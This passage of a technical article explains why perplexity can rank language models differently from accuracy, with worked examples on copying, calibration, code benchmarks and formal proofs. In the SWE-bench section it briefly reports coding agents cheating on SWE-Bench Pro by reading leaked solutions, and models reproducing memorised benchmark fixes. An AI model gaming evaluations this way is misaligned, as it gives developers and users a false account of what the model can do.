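In the copying task, changing one bit of a long input therefore moves each predicted probability by at most some small amount η. The model still gives the bits of α a probability above 1/2, so it writes out α when the input is β. On the bits that the two strings share, the loss changes by less than 2η. On the changed bit, the loss is at most log(1/c), where c is the lowest probability the model ever gives to a bit. If the changed bit is the last one, the difference in average loss is less than

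$$2\eta+\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{1}{c}$$

and both terms shrink as N grows. The bound printed in the paper's appendix has a sign error that makes it negative, but this version leads to the same conclusion.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires bounded position information, which covers both RoPE and the older sinusoidal method. It does not cover models that multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, which lets a single token keep its influence in a long input. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2026) avoids the restriction in another way, by using position values that can grow with the length of the input. The theorem also does not specify the length at which copying must fail, which could be far longer than a real model's finite context.

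The theorem also doesn't compare two models on the same text, as developers do when they use perplexity to choose a model. In such a comparison, the less accurate model can have the lower perplexity. Take a string of 9,999 zeros followed by a single 1. A less confident model that gives every correct bit a probability of 0.99 copies the string perfectly and has a perplexity of 1.0101. The model from the table gets the last bit wrong but has a perplexity of 1.0017. Using the total loss instead of the average would not change the ranking, because both models are evaluated on the same 10,000 bits.

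This result depends on greedy decoding. If the models drew each bit at random from their predictions, the cautious one would copy the whole string correctly with a probability of about 10 to the power of −44, and the other, which has the lower perplexity, would do so about once in 22 million attempts. The lower-perplexity model is worse only for a user who always takes the most probable bit and needs every bit to be right. Counting the share of correct bits would not reveal the problem clearly either, since a copy with one mistake in 10,000 bits scores 99.99%.

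Veličković and colleagues add that the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the model, also vanishes on the wrongly copied string. This is less serious than it sounds, because the gradient from the wrong bit does not have to vanish before averaging, which divides every token's gradient by N.

### Do real models overlook a single token?

Veličković and colleagues also tested copying on a small model and on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, but the results were noisy. In an earlier study, *Transformers need glasses!* (2024), Barbero, Banino and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long string of ones ending in a zero. The model began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. A hint that the digit was not necessarily a one helped considerably, so the model had not completely lost the information.

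Pasten and colleagues gave several models 190 zeros to continue, then changed some of the zeros to ones. When they changed only one, every model still predicted a zero. That fits the continuity theorem but is weak evidence of failure, because zero is a reasonable continuation of a string with one stray digit. In a second, more informative test, they replaced one token in a Python function to create a syntax error and asked the models whether the code would compile. Llama 3 8B changed its answer in only 21% of cases. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, did much better but still failed in at least 20% of cases. These models are now old, so we can infer little about current models from their failure rates.

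### Confidence without a long text

The second argument in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* applies even to one-token answers. Consider questions with two possible answers. A model chooses the right one with accuracy a, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability, 1 − γ, which is its confidence. When it is wrong, the correct answer has only the remaining probability γ. The loss, or log-perplexity, is then

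$$\text{loss}=-a\log(1-\gamma)-(1-a)\log\gamma$$

Model A is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.80. Model B is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.99.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 2.01 |
| B with its confidence corrected | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 1.53 |

B answers more questions correctly, but its perplexity is slightly worse than the 2.00 of a model that always gives each answer a probability of one half. Nearly all of B's loss comes from the 15% of questions it gets wrong, with a loss of 4.6 nats on each.

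Veličković and colleagues plot curves of equal perplexity, which join all combinations of accuracy and confidence that have the same loss. To find the accuracy a′ that a model needs at a new confidence 1 − γ′ to match an existing loss L, one solves the formula for accuracy:

$$a'=\frac{L+\log\gamma'}{\log\gamma'-\log(1-\gamma')}$$

At a confidence of 0.99, a model needs 89.3% accuracy to match A. The required accuracy approaches 100% as confidence approaches 1, because a single error with complete certainty has infinite loss.

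A more confident model can also have lower perplexity even when it is less accurate. A model with 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.60 has a loss of 0.551, while one with 77% accuracy and a confidence of 0.80 has a loss of 0.542. Veličković and colleagues conclude that perplexity tends to favor less confident models. More precisely, for a given accuracy the loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, and it rises faster when confidence is too high than when it is too low. At 80% accuracy, a confidence of 0.90 adds 0.044 nats to the minimum loss and a confidence of 0.70 adds 0.026.

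### Parity on longer strings

To see how often this happens in practice, they trained a Transformer on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The procedure is simple, but it is hard for Transformers to learn in a form that works on longer strings. The model had eight layers and a loss that covers the parity of every initial segment of the string, a design taken from *What makes a good feedforward computational graph?* (2025). They trained it for 5,000 steps on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model, every 100 steps. They then measured loss and accuracy on new strings of the same lengths as in training and on strings of 128 bits.

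On familiar lengths, the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94, so perplexity ranked the checkpoints well. On 128 bits, the correlation was positive, meaning checkpoints with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest perplexities and was among the most confident.

On longer strings, perplexity can rise even as accuracy improves. Suppose an early checkpoint gives both answers a probability of one half at every position. A later checkpoint has mastered the first 16 positions and guesses on the other 112, but gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99 at every position. On 128 bits, accuracy rises from 50% to 56%, but perplexity also rises, from 2.0 to 7.5, because the model is as confident in its guesses as in the answers it has learned. On 16 bits, accuracy reaches 100% and perplexity falls to 1.01.

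The experiment is a clear example of the problem but cannot show how common the problem is. All the checkpoints come from one training run on one task, so they are not independent. The test length is also eight times the longest training length, which is a severe change.

A model can also have a high loss while getting every answer right. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a hand-built Transformer that correctly computes the parity of bit strings of any length. Its confidence falls towards one half as the string grows, and is about 0.50005 at around 100 bits. Its loss therefore approaches 1 bit per answer, the same as for guessing. Adding a normalization step leaves the answers unchanged and can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

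### Is the penalty for overconfidence a fault?

One reply is that B deserves its bad score because it is 99% confident but wrong 15% of the time. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) defines as one whose expected value is lowest when the stated confidence matches the true probability of being right. A model whose confidence matches that probability is calibrated. For example, if a calibrated model makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2017).

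The reply is right that a score for probabilities should penalize B, but it leaves open how large the penalty should be. The Brier score, another proper scoring rule, also rewards honest probabilities, but it squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a wrong answer given with 0.99 confidence has a Brier score of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6. The average Brier score is 0.160 for A and 0.147 for B, so it ranks B ahead, whereas log loss ranks A ahead.

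*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits expected loss into calibration error, which correcting the confidence can remove, and refinement error, which remains after the best possible correction. B has a calibration error of 0.28 nats and a refinement error of 0.42, while A has no calibration error and a refinement error of 0.50. The usual correction, temperature scaling, multiplies all log-probabilities by one constant and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A constant of 0.38 lowers B's confidence from 0.99 to 0.85 without changing any of its answers, and B then has a lower perplexity than A.

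Loss and accuracy also conflict outside constructed examples. When Guo and colleagues trained an image classifier, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss got worse. In one comparison in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a decision tree was more accurate than a random forest, which combines many such trees, but its log loss was 3.00 against the forest's 0.34.

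For language models, the conflict is most likely after further training. Berta and colleagues cite evidence that models trained in a single pass over a large collection are often well calibrated, but that later training for specific tasks tends to undo this. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers improves reasoning but makes models far too confident in wrong answers. Their training method reduced this overconfidence while keeping the accuracy.

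Whether a user should prefer A or B depends on whether someone can check the answers. Suppose a wrong answer costs $10, and a person can check an answer and correct any mistake for $1. A's stated error rate of 20% implies an expected cost of $2 without checking, so its user pays for the check and spends $1 per question. B's stated error rate of 1% implies an expected cost of only 10 cents, so its user skips the check and loses $1.50 per question on average. If nobody can check the answers, A costs $2 per question and B costs $1.50, so B is better.

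Calibrated probabilities therefore matter when someone uses them to decide whether to act, check or ask for help. Guo and colleagues mention a diagnostic system that passes low-confidence cases to a doctor, and a car that relies more on its other sensors when confidence in its camera system's predictions is low. These uses also require confidence to vary from case to case. A is perfectly calibrated, but it reports 0.80 for every question, so it cannot identify the cases that need a doctor.

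Accuracy is the better measure for a user who always takes the top answer, but it has its own distortion because it rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests do this, which encourages models to state falsehoods with confidence.

Perplexity compares models more fairly if their confidence is corrected first, but the correction requires examples with known answers from the kind of data the models will face. A constant fitted on 16-bit parity strings would leave the later checkpoint in the example just as overconfident at 128 bits. For tasks with one correct answer, anyone who computes perplexity already has that answer and can report accuracy from the same predictions with almost no extra work.

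## Source code: predictable text and working programs

Programming tasks usually have many correct answers, but a computer can check any of them by running the program. Researchers can therefore compare how well a model predicts code with how often the programs it writes work. The two are related, since a model that hasn't learned a language's syntax can neither predict code well nor write working programs. But much of what makes code predictable has little to do with solving the problem.

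### Why code is predictable

Most programmers who see `for(i=0;i<10` could supply the next few characters, `;i++){`. *On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) gives this example and argues that real programs are even more repetitive than ordinary English. Syntax narrows the choices, because an open bracket has to close and a statement has to end. The names of variables and functions (identifiers) recur throughout a file. Many files also share boilerplate, such as standard import lines, and programmers often copy whole files from other projects.

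Hindle and colleagues measured how predictable code and English are, using ten Java projects of 62,000 to 1.5 million lines, C programs from ten categories of Ubuntu software, and English text from the Brown Corpus and Project Gutenberg. They removed the comments from the code and split it into the programming language's tokens, such as names, operators and brackets. They trained n-gram models on 90% of each corpus and tested them on the other 10%. These models predict each token from the few before it, based on how often such sequences occur in the training text. The loss on English fell to just under 8 bits per token. On Java it was typically between 3 and 4 bits, a perplexity of 8 to 16, and in some cases below 2 bits.

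This comparison favours Java because every bracket and semicolon counts as a token, and because each Java model was trained and tested on a single project, while the English collection mixed many authors and genres. To find out whether Java's simple syntax explained the result, Hindle and colleagues also trained a model on each project and tested it on the other nine. The loss was always higher than on unseen parts of the same project, so each model had learned its own project's names and habits as well as Java's grammar. The test doesn't show how much of the gap with English comes from grammar, because all ten projects are written in Java.

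*Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) considers whether grammar alone explains why code is more repetitive than English. Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, report that code remains more repetitive even after accounting for its simpler syntax. They attribute this to programmers sticking to familiar forms because people also have to read code. When they rewrote programs without changing the meaning, the new versions usually had less common structures. In a study, human readers' preferences agreed with a language model's scores.

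The task of a code-suggestion tool is to predict the next token well. Hindle and colleagues added suggestions from an n-gram model to those of Eclipse, a popular program for writing Java, and tested the combination on 200 files. With two suggestions at a time, keystrokes saved rose 61%, from 42,743 to 68,798. With ten, they rose 27%. About half of the model's successful suggestions were names specific to the project.

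### How copied files flatter a score

If a file in the test set has a near copy in the training set, a model can predict it from memory. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) looked for such copies in ten collections that researchers had used to train models. Two files counted as duplicates if they shared most of their names and literal values, even if the comments or spacing differed. The share of duplicates ranged from 4.7% to 68.7%, although the creators of all ten collections had already tried to remove exact copies. Many of the duplicates were different versions of the same file, or configuration files with a few changed settings.

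Allamanis then trained a small neural model on a JavaScript collection and tested it with and without the files that had near copies in the training set.

| Measure | With copied files | Without copied files |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, all tokens | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Perplexity, identifiers only | 55.4 | 76.1 |
| Next token guessed correctly | 55.1% | 49.1% |
| Identifier guessed correctly | 17.7% | 8.6% |

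Near copies of test files in the training data lowered the loss by 0.33 bits per token overall and by 0.46 bits on identifiers, which are otherwise the hardest tokens to predict. About 24% of the test files would have had such a copy. If those files were as long as the others, their perplexity must have been around 4 to lower the average this much.

The effect grew with model size, probably because larger models can memorise more. A test set that contains copies of training files can therefore overstate how much better a large model is for users than a small one. Splitting the data by project instead of by file reduces this overlap. In one large Java collection, it cut the share of test files with a copy in the training data from 24.1% to 8.9%.

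Whether to remove duplicates depends on the model's purpose. A code completion tool never has to predict a duplicated file, because a programmer who wants to reuse a file pastes it instead of typing it again. A tool that restores readable names in obfuscated code is repeatedly used on the same libraries, so Allamanis accepts that its test set should contain duplicates.

### Two short programs

Suppose a programmer wants a function that returns the largest number in a list. The first version below works but has an odd variable name. The second has a familiar variable name but the wrong comparison operator, so it returns the smallest number.

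```python
def largest(items):
    qz = items[0]
    for item in items:
        if item > qz:
            qz = item
    return qz
```

```python
def largest(items):
    best = items[0]
    for item in items:
        if item < best:
            best = item
    return best
```

Suppose a version with the name `best` and the operator `>` has 40 tokens and a total loss of 40 bits. Renaming `best` to `qz` might add 10 bits at the first use, because nothing before it makes `qz` likely, and 1 bit at each of the three later uses, because the model can copy the name. Changing `>` to `<` adds only 3.5 bits if the model gives `>` a probability of 0.9 and `<` a probability of 0.08.

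| Version | Total loss in bits | Perplexity | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| `best` with `>` | 40 | 2.00 | yes |
| `qz` with `>` | 53 | 2.51 | yes |
| `best` with `<` | 43.5 | 2.13 | no |

The broken program has a lower perplexity than the working one with the odd name.

Suppose two models differ only in the probabilities they assign at this operator. The first gives the correct `>` a probability of 0.55 and `<` 0.45, and the second reverses these. The second model's perplexity on the correct program is only 0.5% higher, but with greedy decoding it writes the wrong operator every time.

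Mistakes tend to make code less probable. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) cites earlier findings that code with defects has higher entropy than correct code, and that generated programs with higher entropy are less likely to work. The wrong operator in the example fits this pattern because it raised the loss. But a harmless change of name raised it more, so the total loss can't distinguish a mistake from a harmless change.

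A single wrong token can break a program even if the model was confident on average. *Functional Entropy* (2026) tests ways of judging whether a generated database query is correct without knowing the answer, and rates them by Brier score, where lower is better. For queries from five models, the model's average certainty over all tokens scored between 0.53 and 0.73, while its certainty about the least certain token scored between 0.18 and 0.27. Methods that compare how several generated queries behave did slightly better in most cases, with the best one for each model scoring between 0.13 and 0.25. The Brier score exaggerates the weakness of the average, which is probably high for almost every query, because the score penalises overconfidence even when a measure ranks the queries well. The task is also hard, since for at least one model the best of these methods scored about the same as a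 constant guess of 50%, which would score 0.25.

### From matching a solution to passing tests

The one-line function body `return max(items)` would also return the largest number. Because a task can have many correct programs, Chen, Tworek and colleagues argued in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) against scoring programs by similarity to a reference solution. They used BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, to compare programs from Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, with reference solutions. On the four randomly chosen problems they plotted, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped considerably.

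They therefore ran the programs. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a description in English and an average of 7.7 tests. They wrote new problems because public repositories already contain solutions to many existing ones. The score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. To estimate it, they generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the c correct ones and calculated

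$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k programs that contain no correct program. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. For example, if 2 of 10 programs are correct, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no correct program, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.2)³ gives 49%, and its estimates are too low on average.

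Unlike perplexity, pass@k depends on how the model generates text. One Codex model had its best pass@1 at a sampling temperature of 0.2, which favours the most probable tokens, and its best pass@100 at 0.8, which gives more varied programs. With 100 attempts, variety helps because only one has to succeed.

Chen and colleagues also measured how useful the model's probabilities are for finding a working program. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, about a sixth of the improvement possible from always choosing a working program when there was one. Choosing by total log-probability could be slightly worse than picking at random, probably because the total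 favours short programs.

### PolyCoder: perplexity beside HumanEval

*A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (Xu, Alon and colleagues, 2022) compared several models on both measures. It also introduced PolyCoder, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on 249 gigabytes of code in 12 programming languages. The perplexity test used 100 GitHub files per language and excluded repositories in The Pile, the training data of the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models.

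The models had different tokenizers, so Xu and colleagues corrected perplexity in the same way as on PG-19, but divided the total loss by the number of Pygments tokens instead of words. Pygments is a program that splits code into the units of its language. The correction makes models comparable within one language, but not necessarily across languages, because a unit of Python may carry more information than a unit of C.

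| Model | Perplexity, C | Perplexity, Python | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 2.55 | 1.47 | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 2.82 | 2.68 | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 3.69 | 3.00 | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| PolyCoder, 2.7 billion | 2.33 | 3.18 | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| CodeParrot, 1.5 billion | 19.23 | 2.95 | 3.6% | 15.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that Python perplexity correlates well with HumanEval scores and is a useful way to estimate them with little compute. The table supports this for large differences. Codex and GPT-J rank first and second on both measures, but CodeParrot has the third-best Python perplexity and the worst HumanEval scores. With only five models, that mismatch lowers the rank correlation to 0.7.

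CodeParrot trained only on Python files, so it had plenty of practice at predicting Python but little at following English descriptions. This can't fully explain its lower HumanEval score, because PolyCoder also trained only on code and scored higher. The perplexity test may have favoured CodeParrot, since Xu and colleagues describe removing overlap with The Pile but not with CodeParrot's training data. CodeParrot's advantage over PolyCoder is 0.11 bits per Pygments token, a third of the effect that Allamanis measured from copied files. The difference in pass@1 is also small, about three problems out of 164.

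PolyCoder is best known for having the lowest perplexity on C of all the models tested, including Codex. HumanEval contains only Python, so the experiment doesn't show that PolyCoder wrote better C programs. Codex had lower perplexity than PolyCoder in the other eleven languages, but its training data was secret and may have included the test files.

Later work avoids some of these problems by comparing languages within each model. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) ranks programming languages by perplexity separately for 18 models. Shell had the highest perplexity in all 18, and Python had between the eighth and tenth lowest. This agreement suggests that the order depends mostly on the languages and the test files, so it is little help in judging which model is best at programming.

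### Do reference solutions predict success?

A more direct approach is to measure the probability a model assigns to the reference solution for each problem in a benchmark. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, found that this probability tracks pass@k closely as models grow. They used mathematics problems instead of code, and counted an attempt as correct if it reached the right answer.

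They tested eight sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at several points in training. Each model attempted 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. If G is the average probability of the reference solutions, given their problems, the fitted formula is

$$-\log(\text{pass@}k)=\xi_0+K_0\,(-\log G)^{\kappa}$$

The three parameters ξ₀, K₀ and κ depend on the number of attempts k. For comparison, the researchers fitted one formula that uses only training compute and another that uses the numbers of parameters and training tokens. They then fitted each formula to the models trained with less compute and predicted the result of the one trained with the most.

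On GSM8K, the formula based on reference solutions fit visibly more tightly than the one based on compute. Its parameters also hardly changed when Schaeffer and colleagues fitted it using only smaller models, trained with up to about 100,000 times less compute than the largest. The parameters of the other two formulas stabilized only when the fit included models within a factor of about 30 to 300 of the largest. Despite its more stable parameters, the reference-solution formula did not predict clearly better than the other two, as it was slightly more accurate for small k and slightly less accurate for large k. On MATH, its key exponent was stable over only a 100-fold range of compute, compared with a 1,000-fold range for the compute formula.

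This formula is also hard to use for forecasting. Developers know in advance how much compute they will spend, but they would have to make a separate forecast of the probability the finished model will give to the reference solutions.

The paper's formula for G averages probabilities, although the text calls the result an average log-likelihood. G therefore mostly reflects the reference solutions that are easiest to predict. If one short solution has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and the other 127, which are longer, each have 10⁻⁴⁰, the average is about 10⁻¹², and the longer solutions contribute almost nothing to it.

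Schaeffer and colleagues do not know why the probability of one reference solution predicts success so well when many other solutions are correct. The reference's share of the total probability of all correct solutions may stay fairly steady as a model grows. If the reference has a probability of one in a million and makes up a thousandth of the total, the model solves the problem once in a thousand attempts. Doubling the probability of every correct solution then doubles both the reference's probability and the success rate. A change in the model's style could alter the share without changing its ability, which might help explain the weak correlations on HumanEval and MBPP among models that differ only in their tokenizers. The study does not test such differences, because the Pythia models share a design and training data, and it includes no code benchmark.

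### How developers judge coding models now

HumanEval can no longer distinguish between the best models. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, reports that scores on HumanEval and MBPP reached about 95% by 2024–2025. Developers moved to SWE-bench, in which a model works as an agent in a real code repository to fix a reported problem. The evaluator then runs the tests from the original fix. The first scores, in October 2023, were around 2%. About thirty months later, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks screened by people, was 95%.

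*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the best score on Verified was 97% by September 2026. OpenAI had stopped publishing its Verified results in February, after an audit of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. All the leading models tested could also reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, so they had probably seen those tasks in training. Memorising a fix raises a model's pass rate and would also give the reference solution a very low perplexity.

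Many developers now report scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. One model in the review scored 95% on Verified but 80% on Pro. Agents have found ways to cheat on Pro too, for example by reading leaked solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) is a cleaned set of 642 tasks with stricter grading. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing possible faults for it.

The report on *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a model small enough to run on a personal device, shows typical practice. It gives results for SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks in a computer terminal) and LiveCodeBench Pro (programming competitions). To reduce random variation, the developers averaged four runs on SWE-Bench Pro and eight attempts per problem on LiveCodeBench Pro.

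### Where perplexity on code still helps

Tests give little information about a model that fails nearly all of them. If better training data raises a small model's chance of writing a particular correct program from one in a million to one in ten thousand, pass@1 is still close to zero, but the loss on that program falls by 6.6 bits. Developers compare small models of this kind to choose training data, so they need a score that detects such improvements.

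Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compared pass@1 with BPB on the reference solutions, using models trained on 25 different collections of text. For each pair of collections, they checked whether each score gave the two the same order with 150-million-parameter models as with 1-billion-parameter models. They also calculated a signal-to-noise ratio, the spread of scores between models divided by the variation between the last checkpoints of a single training run.

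| Benchmark | Same order, pass@1 | Same order, BPB | Signal-to-noise, pass@1 | Signal-to-noise, BPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 74.3% | 95.7% | 6.1 | 25.1 |
| MBPP | 68.3% | 95.3% | 2.0 | 41.8 |

BPB is the steadier measure. However, Heineman and colleagues used the same measure for both model sizes, so the 95% figures measure how well BPB in small models predicts BPB in larger ones, not whether the chosen collection leads to more working programs. Developers still have to check that with tests on a larger model.

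*Olmix* (2026) applies the same idea to choosing the proportions of different sources in the training data, for general text as well as code. It trains many small models on different mixtures and uses their BPB to predict which mixture will give the lowest average BPB. The experiments use models with 30 million parameters because models with 1 million were unreliable, ranking the mixtures too differently from models with 1 billion.

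Perplexity is also a quick check on a compressed model, as in the cache-compression experiment on PG-19. A large rise on code would clearly indicate damage. A small change is weaker evidence that the model still writes working programs, because compression could lower the probability of `>` from 0.55 to 0.45 with almost no effect on perplexity, and the model could then choose the wrong operator. Developers can find such errors by running the original and compressed models on the same programming tests.

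## Formal proofs: predicted text and accepted proofs

Formal proofs face a stricter test than programs, which can pass their tests and still contain mistakes. Mathematicians write formal proofs using software called a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Metamath, which has its own language for definitions, theorems and proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms, the theorem's assumptions or earlier results. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts existing proofs, then use the checker to count how many theorems the model proves itself.

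### What the checker guarantees

Most Lean proofs are a series of tactics, short commands that each change the remaining goal. *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) explains that tactics are small programs that generate a detailed logical record, the proof term. A small trusted program called the kernel then checks this record, so a faulty tactic can't get a wrong proof accepted if the kernel is sound. Metamath has only one kind of step, which applies a known theorem by substituting expressions for its variables. A Metamath verifier can be written in several hundred lines of code, according to *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020).

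Evaluators still have to check that an accepted file proves the intended result. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, so a file can compile without proving anything. In a *MathCoPilot* (2026) experiment, Lean accepted six of a model's files for 21 problems, but three of the six contained no proof, and the evaluators counted them as failures. The formal statement can also misrepresent the intended problem. Several research groups have made corrected versions of miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems, and *Thinking Machines* (2025) notes that this makes scores hard to compare.

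### One lemma among routine tokens

One miniF2F problem, which Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) use as an example in *Llemma*, asks for the remainder when twice a number is divided by 5, if the number itself leaves a remainder of 3. A one-line Lean proof is enough:

```lean
theorem double (k : ℕ) (h : k % 5 = 3) :
    2 * k % 5 = 1 := by
  simp [Nat.mul_mod, h]
```

The symbol `%` gives the remainder, and `simp` simplifies the goal using the facts in brackets. The lemma `Nat.mul_mod` lets Lean take the remainder of each factor before multiplying. Lean then uses the assumption `h` to replace `k % 5` with 3. The product is 2 × 3 = 6, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. If the model writes `Nat.mul_comm` instead, the proof fails. That lemma is true, but it only swaps the two factors, so `k % 5` never appears and Lean can't apply `h`.

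Suppose a tokenizer splits the last line into ten tokens, and a model gives `mod` a probability of 0.3 and `comm` a probability of 0.5. If the other nine tokens have a total loss of 5 bits, the working line, with `mod`, has a perplexity of 1.60, and the failing line, with `comm`, has a perplexity of 1.52. With greedy decoding, the model writes the failing line every time.

A checker allows repeated attempts. If the model draws this token 32 times, it almost certainly picks `mod` at least once, and Lean accepts the version that works. If `mod` had a probability of 0.02, the chance of picking it at least once would be only 48%. The loss on the decisive token therefore affects whether the model finds a proof, but perplexity averages it with the loss on brackets and commas.

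Lean's `omega` tactic also proves this theorem in one word. A model can use it to write an accepted proof while giving the reference proof a very low probability. In *TheoremBench* (2026), accepted proofs were often much longer than the human-written ones, so the provers were not simply reproducing the reference text.

### A small corpus and the lookup of lemmas

Formal proofs take so much work to write that training data is scarce. Azerbayev and colleagues mention a code collection with more than 700 gigabytes of Python but only 322 megabytes of Lean. Han and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.5 person-years per megabyte of formal mathematics.

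The Isabelle corpus of Wu and colleagues covers topics from logic and analysis to cryptography, but it is also small, and training on it stopped after about 13 billion tokens because of overfitting.

Wu and colleagues checked by hand ten cases in which the model predicted a lemma's name. In eight of them, its memory search had retrieved the body of that lemma from earlier in the theory. For example, while completing the name `markov_inequality` at token 29,721, the model retrieved part of that lemma from about 21,600 tokens earlier. In the other two cases, it retrieved text close to the lemma's body. This is good evidence that a model can connect a name with a distant statement and use it to predict text.

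Ten cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could be from about 44% to 97%. In one published example the retrieved text was only 192 tokens back, so distance was not always a factor.

The larger limitation is that the human author had already chosen the lemma. In the `markov_inequality` example, the text already contained "mark", and the model had to supply "ov". In the other published examples that involve a name, the model's prediction also starts partway through the name or after it. Finishing a name is much easier than deciding which of thousands of lemmas will advance a proof.

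*Scaling Transformer to 1M tokens and beyond with RMT* (Bulatov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2024) includes a test that is closer to this choice. Its model, like the Block-Recurrent Transformer, passes a few summary vectors from each segment of text to the next. Each training example contained a Lean theorem, then relevant and irrelevant lemmas in random order, then the human-written proof. To predict the proof well, the model had to identify the relevant lemmas and retain their names.

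Bulatov and colleagues used a model with 1.3 billion parameters, ten memory vectors and segments of about 2,000 tokens. Perplexity was lower than for the same model without memory, but training on four or more segments did not improve predictions on longer sequences. They describe the effect of remembering relevant lemmas as "less notable". They suspect the model mainly learned to remember the start of a lemma split by a segment boundary so that it could predict the end, which lowers perplexity without helping with the proof. Ten vectors may also be too few to preserve many exact names, whereas the memory of Wu and colleagues stores an entry for every token. Neither experiment tested whether a model could write a proof that a checker would accept.

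### Loss and proof rate side by side

Polu and Sutskever measured both perplexity and proof rate for GPT-f, a series of models trained on Metamath's main library of about 38,000 theorems. Han and colleagues did the same for Lean but reported loss, which the table converts to perplexity assuming they used natural logarithms. *Diffusion-Proof* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model with a diffusion model of the same size, both trained on the same 300,000 Lean examples. The table also includes Llemma's Lean results, although its developers did not report perplexity on formal proofs.

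| Study | Model | Perplexity on proofs | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polu and Sutskever | 160 million parameters, no pre-training | 1.041 | 29.0% |
| | 160 million, pre-trained on mathematics and code | 1.029 | 34.8% |
| | 700 million, pre-trained, no synthetic proofs | 1.024 | 40.3% |
| | 700 million, pre-trained, with synthetic proofs | 1.024 | 42.6% |
| Han and colleagues | 121 million, tactics and all extra tasks | 3.42 | 35.1% |
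| | 837 million, tactics only | 2.77 | 32.2% |
| | 837 million, tactics and some extra tasks, less pre-training | 2.77 | 40.4% |
| | 837 million, tactics and all extra tasks | 2.48 | 48.4% |
| Azerbayev and colleagues | 7 billion | not reported | 26.2% |
| | 34 billion | not reported | 25.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 billion, ordinary | nearly the same | 43.9% |
| | 7 billion, diffusion | nearly the same | 48.4% |

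Only rows from the same study are comparable, because the proof languages, theorems and search methods differ.

For GPT-f, perplexity is a good guide to proof rate, with a correlation of −0.89 across the 13 models for which Polu and Sutskever give both figures. The perplexities differ only slightly, but the differences add up because a Metamath step often has hundreds of tokens. Over 200 tokens, lowering perplexity from 1.041 to 1.024 makes the human-written step about 27 times as likely. The two 700-million-parameter models with equal perplexity differ by 2.3 percentage points in proof rate, but with only about 1,000 test theorems, this could be chance.

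The Lean results are less consistent. Across 11 models in the study by Han and colleagues, the correlation is −0.63. Two models with the same loss differ by 8 percentage points in the share of 3,071 theorems they prove, a gap far too large to be due to chance. A model with 121 million parameters proves more theorems than one with 837 million, despite having much higher perplexity.

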